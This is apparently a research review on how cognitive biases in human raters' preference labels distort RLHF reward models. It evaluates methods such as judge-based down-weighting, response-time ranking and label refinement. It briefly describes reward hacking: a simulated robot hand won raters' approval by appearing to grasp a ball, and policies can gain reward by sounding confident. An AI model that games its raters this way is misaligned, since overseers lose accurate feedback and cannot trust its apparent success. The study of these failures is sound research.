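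RewardExplainer's altered pairs raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on the broken-reasoning category of RewardHackBench from 77.9% to 84.3%, but the Skywork model's score did not change. This category measures whether a reward model rejects a flawed answer, so the results don't show whether the method can correct labels from raters who all found the flawed answer convincing.

Developers could, in principle, use questions about cognitive biases as the trusted set. BRU has 205, about four times as many as Min and colleagues needed to detect a preference for length. But length is a single feature of every answer, while neglecting base rates and committing the conjunction fallacy are different mistakes that may affect a reward model differently. Trusted answers to the Linda problem might help identify wrong labels on similar personality sketches but not on questions about base rates.

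## Can bias be told apart from preference?

Every method so far that could overturn a biased majority used something besides the raters' labels, such as trusted answers, a benchmark or a judge. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that labels alone cannot separate what raters value from how they err. Any correction therefore adds an assumption about which choices are mistakes. Horter and colleagues get that assumption from a language model.

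### What the labels leave open

Xing describes the log-odds of a choice between two answers as

log-odds = default tendency + attention × true reward difference.

The true reward is the value a rater would give an answer after considering everything relevant. Attention works like β, except that it can vary from pair to pair and can't be negative. The default tendency is whatever pushes raters toward one answer regardless of its merits, such as its position or format.

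If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default tendency, the learned rewards are the true rewards multiplied by a constant, and the ranking is correct. Some default tendencies also fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. If raters give every familiar-sounding answer a bonus, the reward model learns the true reward plus the bonus. Typicality bias has this form, so checking the labels for inconsistencies would not reveal it.

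An even vote may also mean either that the two answers are about equally good or that one contains a serious error that few raters notice. In the second case, collecting more labels helps only slowly. With a true gap of 1, Xing's lower bound for identifying the better answer with a 5% error rate is 4 labels when attention is 1 and 325 when attention is 0.1.

Whatever rewards and attention are assumed, some default tendency makes the formula match the observed votes. Suppose 25% of raters choose the ground-truth answer, which gives log-odds of −1.10. Every row of the table fits this vote equally well.

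| True lead of the ground-truth answer | Attention | Default tendency |
|---|---|---|
| −1.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | any value | −1.10 |
| 1 | 1 | −2.10 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −1.20 |

In the first row, the raters are right and the "ground truth" is wrong. In the last two, a bias has turned the majority against the better answer. Without a default tendency, the majority in this model would always favor the better answer, so a bias can change the majority only through that tendency. The size of the tendency can't be inferred from the votes.

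### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can cause errors even without a default tendency. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages are hard to notice. The table shows one version of Xing's example, with 100 votes for each pair.

| Pair | True reward difference | Attention | Log-odds | Votes for the better answer |
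|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60 |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88 |

The better answer in each pair wins most of the votes, but the fitted reward is higher for B (about 1.11) than for A (about 0.98), with C at 0. The Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total wins when every pair gets the same number of votes. A wins 120 votes (60 against B and 60 against C), and B wins 128 (40 against A and 88 against C). At the optimization strength that Horter and colleagues used, this small gap in reward multiplies the odds of B over A by more than 20 in the optimal policy.

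No set of rewards can match these votes exactly. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around any cycle must add up to zero. Here they are 0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A, which add up to 2.0.

This kind of reversal can occur only if raters compare at least three answers with one another, or if the reward model applies what it learns from one prompt to other prompts. Each question in the experiments by Horter and colleagues had only two answers. In Xing's terms, their simulated bias is a default tendency, and a cycle test could not have detected it.

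### A cycle test on real votes

Xing looked for such cycles in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After Xing excluded ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs remained. Xing then split the log-odds into a part that a single reward per model could produce and a cyclic part that it could not.

The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total. In simulated votes that followed a Bradley–Terry model exactly, it averaged 2.5% by chance and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). The misfit is real but small, with about 0.0034 bits of information lost per vote, or roughly 0.0013 after allowing for sampling noise, so a single reward per model still describes these votes well.

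The test does not show that limited attention caused the cycles. The votes combine many prompts and raters, and cycles can arise if different models are good at different tasks, even when every rater is careful. The website also chose which models to compare. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened (p = 0.06).

The results by subject give mixed support to the attention explanation. The cyclic share exceeded chance most in coding, at 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, but the difference was not significant. There was no excess in mathematics, although answers there can also be hard to check.

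### Why simplicity does not settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of a person's behavior would not be enough to tell bias apart from preference. They describe behavior as the result of a reward function and a planner, the process that turns goals into actions, errors included. Any reward function can produce any behavior if it is paired with the right planner.

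A student who chooses the wrong statement about Linda probably wants to pick the more likely one and makes a mistake. But the student could also be perfectly rational and want exactly what they chose, want the opposite of what they choose and fail every time, or have no preferences and follow fixed habits. More observations of the same student would fit all four explanations.

Scientists often prefer the simplest of such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program that assumes people always want what they do is shorter than an accurate account of human error, which has to specify, for example, why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds almost nothing to a program's length, so simplicity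 can't distinguish a reward function from its negative either.

They prove that, in a reasonable programming language, the implausible explanations are close to the simplest possible. They conjecture, based on informal arguments, that the sensible explanation is longer. They conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as rational.

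People often make such assumptions about one another, and they usually but not always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, in which people disagreed about the rational answer. Some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side.

### Evidence beyond the choice

Recording how long people take to choose can reveal more than their choices alone. Xing analyzed an earlier experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, so the correct answers and the size of each difference were known. Their choices revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but their average response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences.

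Response times could help distinguish options that raters value almost equally from options with a large difference that raters find hard to see. They are less promising for detecting a shared bias. If most people quickly choose the wrong statement about Linda, the comparison will look easy.

Another way to tell them apart is to change the situation and see how people react. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) studies simulated users who learn which of several options succeeds most often. Suppose two options succeed 30% and 80% of the time, but a biased user perceives half of all failures as successes. The options then seem to succeed 65% and 90% of the time, and the user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options really succeed that often. Classifiers that saw only the users' actions did no better than guessing at which users were biased, even with 800 actions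 per user.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against one's beliefs, was easier to expose. Biechy and colleagues made a user's favored option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave it up while biased users kept choosing it, and after 16 failures in a row the two groups were easy to tell apart. The method can fail for a bias that does not depend on what the user already believes. Biechy and colleagues consider 16 failures far too disruptive for real use and oppose fabricating outcomes.

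A milder intervention would be to ask raters again under better conditions, such as the payments and group discussions used in the study by Charness and colleagues. Treating the second answer as the true preference is still a normative assumption, but raters can at least say whether they accept it.

### What a model of the bias can add

Biased choices can still reveal what people prefer, given a good model of their errors. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known goals and biases and tried to infer the goals from their behavior. Treating systematic errors as random noise sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the behavior and keeping the initial guess. With the correct model of the errors, biased behavior often revealed more about the goals than perfectly rational behavior did.

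In one simulation, a driver had one of four possible goals. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever the goal, so the behavior revealed almost nothing about it. A driver who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on the goal, which gave about half the information needed to identify it. In many of the simulations, knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was enough to make better inferences than assuming random noise.

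Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a model of human behavior has to be. They constructed cases where a tiny error in the model makes the inferred reward badly wrong. They also proved that, under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the error in the model. When they used demonstrations by ten people in a spacecraft-landing game, the inferred reward improved steadily as the model came closer to the people's real behavior, which supports the more optimistic result.

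These results show that a good model of human error is valuable, but not how to obtain one from choices alone, which is the question Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Chan and colleagues knew the true goals because they had programmed them, and Hong and colleagues assumed that the correct model of human behavior identifies a single reward.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modeling what raters believe they are judging. In a well-known case, a simulated robot hand moved in front of a ball, and raters who watched a video approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. Developers who know about this false belief can attribute the approval to grasping rather than to the hand's misleading position. Lang and Forré prove that this approach can remove the ambiguity about what raters value if the raters' beliefs cover enough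 different combinations of features. The proof assumes that developers have a suitable model of those beliefs.

The method of Horter and colleagues gives suspect choices a low weight. Unlike a full model of the bias, it doesn't infer what a biased choice reveals about the rater's true preference, so it cannot gain the extra information that Chan and colleagues found.

### How well the judge recognizes bias

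On BRU, Horter and colleagues found that ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking gave the biased answer the higher bias score in 98.0% of pairs overall, and in more than 93% of pairs for each of the eight biases. On CogBias, the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct was right in 82.2% of pairs. Its accuracy was significantly better than chance for 24 of the 29 biases.

The CogBias figure includes a correction. For some biases, the judge tended to pick the wrong answer as the more biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labeled examples of each bias to identify these biases, then reversed the judge's scores for every question on them. They point out that they did not train the judge on correct answers. However, the 580 labeled examples still determine whether the judge's scores are reversed for each bias, which raters' choices alone cannot show.

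Twenty examples are enough when the judge is clearly right or clearly wrong. If it is right 70% of the time, the chance that it gets fewer than half of the examples right is about 2%. If it is right 60% of the time, the chance is about 13%, and reversing its scores would then make them worse.

The method's benefit depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the policy chose the ground-truth answer more than 80 percentage points more often than with constant β. For the four biases with accuracy below 55%, the increase was at most 1 point. The overall score of 67.6% therefore averages results for biases that the method almost eliminated and biases that it barely changed.

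The break-even condition predicts a sharp divide of this kind. Suppose the judge is right with probability *a* and the weights are close to 0 or 1. With three biased labels for each truthful one, the truthful labels keep a total weight proportional to *a* and the biased labels keep 3(1 − *a*), so the truthful labels outweigh the biased ones if *a* is above 75%. This fits the observation that judge accuracy was below 80% for every bias with almost no improvement. At five to one, the judge would have to be right more than 83% of the time.

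Horter and colleagues note that even with an ineffective judge, the results were no worse than with constant β. But the policy with constant β chose the ground-truth answer only 1.8% of the time, so its score could hardly have been lower. A poor judge could do more harm when most of the labels are right.

### The noise test

To see how much error the method can tolerate, Horter and colleagues added random noise to the bias scores until the judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. They recalculated the weights but did not train new reward models or policies. They then computed

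ratio = average weight advantage of the truthful label when the judge is right / average weight advantage of the biased label when the judge is wrong.

The ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12. Because it stayed above 1, they concluded that the method is relatively insensitive to the judge's errors.

A ratio above 1 is a much weaker requirement than the break-even condition. It ignores how often the judge is wrong and how many biased labels there are. At 57% accuracy and a ratio of 1.12, the average weight of truthful labels can be at most

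(0.57 × 1.12) / 0.43 = 1.5

times the average weight of biased ones. Biased labels that outnumber truthful ones three to one would still have at least twice their total weight. A reward model that learned one general lesson from all the questions would therefore learn the bias, even though the method passes the test. The results for the four biases with a judge accuracy below 55% are better evidence, because they come from a trained policy.

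### Could the judge label the pairs itself?

If a judge can tell which answer is more biased, developers could use it to label every pair and ignore the raters. Horter and colleagues did not test this baseline, and it may well have beaten their method. On BRU, the judge assessed 98.0% of the pairs correctly, but the policy chose the ground-truth answer only 49.2% of the time.

One CogBias experiment comes close to the missing baseline. It used equal numbers of truthful and biased labels, and only the judge's scores broke the tie. The policy scored 82.7%, compared with 67.6% when the ratio was three to one.

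Using the judge's labels would also lower the accuracy the judge must exceed for the correct answer to win, from 75% to 50%. This could help with biases that the judge recognizes only moderately well.

The best reply is that real raters are often right. Suppose the judge is right 82% of the time and errs independently of the raters. The bias-score weights mostly keep the labels on which the raters and the judge agree. The table compares the accuracy of those labels with the judge's own accuracy.

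| Raters are right | Accuracy of the judge's labels | Accuracy of labels on which both agree | Share of labels on which both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82% | 60% | 34% |
| 50% | 82% | 82% | 50% |
| 75% | 82% | 93% | 66% |

Down-weighting produces more accurate labels than the judge does whenever raters are right more than half the time. When a bias has led most raters to the wrong answer, which is the case down-weighting was designed for, the judge's labels are more accurate. A dataset may contain both kinds of question, so the better choice depends on how common each kind is.

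A second reply is that the judge only has to identify the more biased answer, and the less biased of two poems is not necessarily the better one. Down-weighting can leave such comparisons to the raters, as long as the judge can label both answers unbiased. The CogBias judge did not have this option, and pairs with no difference in its bias judgments lost nearly all their weight. On ordinary preference data, the method would therefore discard many of the labels on which raters are most useful. A judge that scores each answer separately would avoid this problem.

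There is also some evidence that removing suspect labels is safer than reversing them. Yeh and Li found that removal led to higher reward scores than reversal, and they examined 50 suspect pairs to find out why. Many came from poor prompts, such as a greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Both answers were often generic or invented, so reversing the label could not produce a useful example. However, reversal did better than removal on two of the four datasets when GPT-4o both flagged the pairs and compared the trained models' answers with those of a model trained on the original data. These comparisons used only 200 prompts per dataset, so the differences could be due to chance.

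Horter and colleagues expect even a weak judge to give promising results, citing research in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperformed the weaker model. That research supports the missing baseline at least as well, because the strong model learned directly from the weak model's labels.

### The judge's own biases

The calculation above assumes that the judge and the raters make different mistakes. Language models learn from human text and human feedback, so they may share some of the raters' biases. If the judge favors the same wrong answer as the raters, it gives that answer a low bias score. Training then down-weights the few correct labels instead of the biased ones.

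*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of six cognitive biases in language-model judges, which found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. According to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a study of moral decisions found that framing shifted language models' responses by 45%, compared with 5% for people. A survey found that prompts to watch for biases worked well, but another study found that the usual remedies did little to reduce anchoring.

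Judges that can check the evidence can still be influenced by misleading information in the prompt. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that could inspect the results of an AI system's work. In one example, a judge confirmed that the system had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly. When the prompt also included a false warning attributed to an expert, the judge still confirmed the 200 rows but gave the work 0.70 instead of 0.99 and failed it. Knowing which answer the rater chose could influence a judge in the same way. On CogBias, Horter and colleagues reduced this risk by asking which of the two answers was more biased and then scoring both.

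Judges also have weaknesses in how they read answers. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a "fallacy-oversight" bias, in which a judge checks the conclusion but misses errors in the reasoning. This matters little when the answer is a single option, as in the Linda problem, but more when a long medical answer reaches a plausible diagnosis by ignoring half the symptoms. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites evidence that language-model judges penalize expressions of uncertainty, while people do not. Such a judge could mistake an appropriately cautious answer for a biased one.

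In most of this research, judges decided which answer was better or how good it was. Horter and colleagues asked which answer was more biased, and a model may do better when asked about bias directly. The 98.0% accuracy on BRU suggests that a recent model can do this well on textbook examples. Errors in open-ended answers are probably harder to recognize, and the BRU result does not measure them.

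### The charge of paternalism

A developer who gives a person's choice less weight because a language model classifies it as biased is overruling that person. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that a model trained on biased choices would pass those biases on to its users, who might accept its answers without much thought.

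The reply is strongest for the Linda problem, where logic determines the answer. Even there, when Tversky and Kahneman showed students an argument for each answer, 65% found the argument for the wrong answer more convincing. The reply also agrees with an earlier study that Horter and colleagues cite, in which people sometimes preferred machines to follow the intention of an instruction over its literal wording.

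However, the method isn't limited to such situations. The formula lowers the weight of any choice with a high bias score, whether or not psychologists have studied the question. Even some well-studied cases are open to dispute. Someone who turns down a profitable gamble may be showing loss aversion, or may be unable to afford the loss. A person who can't afford the loss could defend the choice after any amount of reflection, but a judge looking for loss aversion would see only the refusal.

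## From simulated bias to real raters

Horter and colleagues constructed every label in their experiments, so they could set the strength of the bias exactly. But they could not learn how often real raters produce a biased majority, or whether a judge would recognize one. They also fixed several things that vary in ordinary preference data.

### What the simulation fixed

Every question had a known right answer. Horter and colleagues used these answers to create the labels, choose the constants k and θ, and score the policies. Developers with ordinary data would have much less guidance for setting the threshold. Horter and colleagues expect the best settings to differ between datasets and groups of raters.

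Many ordinary comparisons have no right answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three ways to understand a rater's judgment: as an extension of the developers' judgment, as evidence, or as an exercise of authority. Down-weighting best fits the view of judgments as evidence, since evidence can be unreliable. If raters have the authority to decide how a model should behave, developers need a better reason to discount a choice than a judge's suspicion of bias.

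Every question also came with one named bias, and Horter and colleagues used these names when they corrected the CogBias judge. Ordinary pairs don't come with a named bias. A pair may involve no bias, or two that favor different responses, so the judge would probably be less accurate. With three biased labels for each truthful one, its accuracy must not fall below 75%. A stronger judge than the one used for CogBias would help.

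In the simulation, each pair had several conflicting labels, but large projects typically collect only one label per comparison (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, *ResponseRank*, 2025). *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) traces this practice to the assumption that a judgment does not depend on who gives it or how the question is framed. Suppose 1,000 questions have one label each, and 750 of those labels are biased. A perfect judge would remove the 750 and leave those questions unlabeled, whereas in the simulation it would leave a truthful label on all 1,000. The method is weaker with single labels because the reward model would have to generalize from a quarter of the questions. Single labels would not help a constant weight, because a model that generalizes across similar questions would still learn the majority's choice.

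The share of biased labels was the same on every question, except in one test that varied it at random. This uniformity is the main reason the method's advantage over a constant β reached 66 percentage points on CogBias. If raters had a biased majority on only one question in ten, and the method worked equally well on those questions, the overall gain would be 6.6 points.

The other nine questions would probably be affected little. Where raters are right 75% of the time, all-or-nothing weights reverse the correct majority only if the judge is right less than 25% of the time. The usual harm would be lost labels, though a judge that consistently gets one kind of question wrong could still do damage.

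Finally, the policies answered with A or B. On CogBias, these were the least and most biased options available, so the difference is easier to spot than between two long answers that also vary in tone, length and accuracy. Free text also gives a policy more ways to earn reward without improving, such as sounding more confident. However, the two-letter format may exaggerate the harm from a constant β. The untrained model already chose the biased option often, so training had a lot of bias to amplify. With a modern model that almost never commits the conjunction fallacy in its own writing, a biased reward model would have much less bias to amplify.

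### Raters in a hurry

People are more prone to cognitive biases under time pressure, according to research that Horter and colleagues cite. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested what happens to training when the supervisors are hurried people or small language models. The supervisor wrote example answers, and the researchers trained a larger model to imitate them. The supervisor then compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used these comparisons in two ways.

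One method was ordinary DPO. The other, iterative label refinement, used the comparisons to improve the training examples. The researchers split the examples in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model answer the prompts from the other half. If the supervisor preferred a new answer to the existing example, the new answer could replace it, with replacements limited to 15% of the dataset per round. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the revised examples.

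With small models as supervisors, DPO brought little or no improvement on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction following, while refinement helped in all four setups. DPO did improve the mathematics model when a perfect supervisor made the comparisons. With the unreliable supervisor, a weak penalty for moving away from the original model let DPO learn the supervisor's mistakes. A strong penalty prevented this but kept the model too close to the original to correct enough of its errors.

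For the human version, crowdworkers spent one to two minutes on each of 1,000 example answers. They then judged 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds, with 30 to 60 seconds per comparison. As judged by GPT-4o, refinement again improved a 70-billion-parameter model more than DPO did. One worker had explained "random forest" as an unmapped natural forest, and another replaced this with the model's description of the machine learning method.

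The study is good evidence that hurried people write poor examples, but weak evidence that they choose the wrong answer. Ye and colleagues found that the human results most resembled the simulations that combined poor examples with reliable comparisons. People seem to have found it fairly easy to compare everyday answers in under a minute. The study had no unhurried group, so the effect of the time limit itself is unknown.

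Refinement would not solve the problem of a biased majority either, because it improves the examples only if the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. If most raters share a mistake, they will replace good examples with bad ones.

### Evaluators who trust the model

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) comes closer to showing a wrong majority among real evaluators. The researchers gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned a language model, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Each person got three questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly and one that it got wrong.

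| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the model | 55% |
| Participants afterwards | 71% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The probability that participants gave to the model's direct answer rose from 53% to 81%. It rose less when that answer was wrong. In the 192 cases where the direct answer was wrong, participants finished with the right answer in only 72, or 38%. In 20 of those 72, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation.

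A ratio of about five to three against the right answer is milder than the simulation's three to one, but it is enough to teach a reward model the wrong ranking. It can also arise without poor reasoning. Someone who accepted the model's direct answer every time would have scored 75%, better than the participants did. A judge that looks for fallacies might not flag such a choice unless it also had the relevant legal or medical knowledge.

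Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers, written by a language model. They finished with 73% right, compared with 69% for the others, and Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments helped when the model was wrong, but the group's probability estimates were less accurate on a standard measure. The chance of a £6 bonus had no significant effect. The bonus depended on whether the same language model could answer similar questions better by imitating how the participant had questioned it. This was a much less direct incentive than the payment for correct answers that helped on the Linda problem.

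In a second study, people who researched a model's long answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. More time and information therefore don't guarantee a better label, which matters for any method that treats a careful second judgment as the truth.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either did alone, and concluded that the participants had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked. This supports keeping raters' labels instead of relying on a judge alone, but the advantage shrinks as models learn more.

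### Training raters and changing the question

Developers could try to prevent biased labels instead of correcting them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests whether researchers can change how people make comparisons without changing what people value.

Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching its goal. People can judge a path by the points it earns or by how close its decisions come to the best possible ones. A path that collects a coin while heading away from the goal may earn more points than another path but involve worse decisions. The researchers tried to get participants to use one standard or the other. "Closer" in the table means a statistically significant shift toward the intended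 standard.

| Intervention | People per group | Judging by points | Judging by decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number for each path | 39–43 | Closer | Closer |
| Teach people to use the standard | 10 | Closer | Closer |
| Teach it in one game, test it in another | 10 | Closer | No difference |
| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly closer | No significant change |

The standard question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. Changing a question is easy, but the effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to focus people on expected outcomes significantly shifted them toward judging decisions instead.

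Raters who followed a standard more closely did not always produce a better reward model. People trained to judge by points followed that standard well, but the rewards learned from their choices led to worse behavior than the rewards learned from the untrained group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to limits on what such comparisons can reveal about the reward.

None of these tasks involved language-model answers, and the aim was to get people to follow a chosen standard, not to remove a cognitive bias. Still, error checklists affected quality scores and discussion affected answers to the Linda problem, which suggests that similar changes could help with text. A developer who wants to know which statement is more probable should at least ask raters that, rather than which answer they prefer.

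D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, treat collecting and using raters' preferences as survey research. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards in four areas: whether the questions measure what they are meant to measure, whom the raters represent, how developers combine the answers, and how they interpret those answers. Developers tell raters in advance what counts as a good answer, then filter out or merge disagreements. D'Alonzo and colleagues also read OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onward and conclude that companies disclose too little about this process. Without the instructions and a description of the raters, outsiders can't tell whether a shared preference comes from the raters themselves or from their instructions.

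### Response time and agreement

Websites can easily record response times. Kaufmann and colleagues treated faster choices as stronger preferences. Their method, ResponseRank, compares times only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by the same rater, because some people are slower than others. It sorts each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster comparisons.

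In simulations, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The result did not carry over to the MultiPref dataset, in which four crowdworkers labeled each comparison. Response time performed poorly there, possibly because raters also had to spend time explaining their choices and rating several qualities.

A reward model that used agreement among the four raters to estimate the strength of each preference was 3.0 points more accurate on RewardBench 2 than the ordinary model, and it matched that model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Asking raters whether their preference was clear or slight raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

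However, treating agreement as a sign of strong preference would make a shared bias worse. If 85% of people choose the wrong statement about Linda, four independent raters will all choose it about 52% of the time and will all choose the right one about once in 2,000 cases. ResponseRank would treat the unanimous mistakes as especially strong preferences and widen the reward gap in favor of the wrong statement.

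### Raters under stress

A rater's judgment may also change during the work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that long exposure to distressing material could make raters favor answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They have no direct evidence. Studies and press reports document psychological strain among content moderators, but there is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

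Their argument for taking the possibility seriously is mathematical. Let p₀ be the share of raters who would normally choose the more comforting answer, f the fraction of labels given under stress, and δ the amount by which stress raises the chance of that choice. The observed share is

p₀ + f·δ.

If raters would otherwise be evenly split, 20% of the labels come from stressed raters, and stress makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer wins 53% of the votes. Collecting more labels under the same conditions will not remove the extra 3 points. The learned reward gap is 0.12, but at the optimization strength that Horter and colleagues used, it multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by about 20 in the optimal policy. A 3-point shift changes the majority only when the vote would otherwise be very close.

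Shared working conditions would make such a shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation for preference raters.

The proposed audit tests five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to disturbing content. Testing it requires records that only AI companies and their contractors have. Outsiders can test whether models give unusually validating replies to prompts about distress but not to neutral ones. A positive result would be ambiguous, because a company may have deliberately trained its model to respond that way. If raters' preferences stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes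 in topics, instructions and models, that would count against the hypothesis.

### An experiment with quick and careful labels

The missing experiment would collect quick and careful judgments of the same answers, then train models on them. The closest precedent is small and did not involve training. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people used a browser extension for two weeks. It prompted them to rate a chatbot conversation straight away, and again after a related event such as a booking confirmation. Of 182 conversations, 71 had a second rating. Trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), mostly downward, and participants explained that they had since checked other sources or revisited their options. They rated single conversations, so the ratings don't show whether they would have chosen a different answer.

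A larger study could use three kinds of questions: reasoning problems with a provable answer, factual questions that experts can check, and open-ended requests. One group of raters would choose between two written answers in under a minute. Another group would get more time, read arguments for both sides, have a chance to discuss them, and be paid for accuracy where it can be checked. Using separate groups would prevent raters from defending their first choice, because they would judge each pair only once. A smaller group could judge the same pairs twice, some weeks apart, to measure how individuals' judgments change.

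Each question needs many raters. If 60% of people would choose the wrong answer, a panel of 25 will miss this about 15% of the time, while a panel of 101 will miss it about 2% of the time. At 45 seconds per choice, collecting 101 labels on each of 400 questions would take about 500 hours, which is feasible for a research project. The researchers could then draw one label per pair for some training runs and several for others, to see how much the method depends on repeated labels.

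They would train a reward model and a policy in each of the following ways.

| Training data | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Quick labels with β = 1 | How much of the raters' bias reaches the policy |
| Quick labels with β from the bias score | Whether adaptive weights reduce it |
| Quick labels, without the flagged ones | Whether the formula beats a simple cutoff |
| Quick labels, with careful labels for flagged pairs | Whether relabeling beats down-weighting |
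| The judge's own labels | Whether raters add useful information |
| Fewer labels, all careful, at the same total cost | Whether prevention beats correction |

The judge should not see which answer a rater chose or which bias the researchers expect. The researchers should set the judge's threshold on separate questions. The policies should write full answers to new prompts. Experts could check the factual answers, and careful raters who don't know how each policy was trained could judge the rest. Each version needs several training runs, because differences between runs could otherwise be mistaken for effects of the method.

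If the majority labels from quick and careful rating rarely differ, adaptive weights have little to correct, and a constant β may be good enough. If they often differ and the judge flags the mistaken ones, adaptive weights should beat a constant β on real data, as they did in the simulation. If they differ but the judge misses the mistakes, only the careful labels would help. On the open-ended requests, careful raters may disagree with one another, leaving no majority error to correct.
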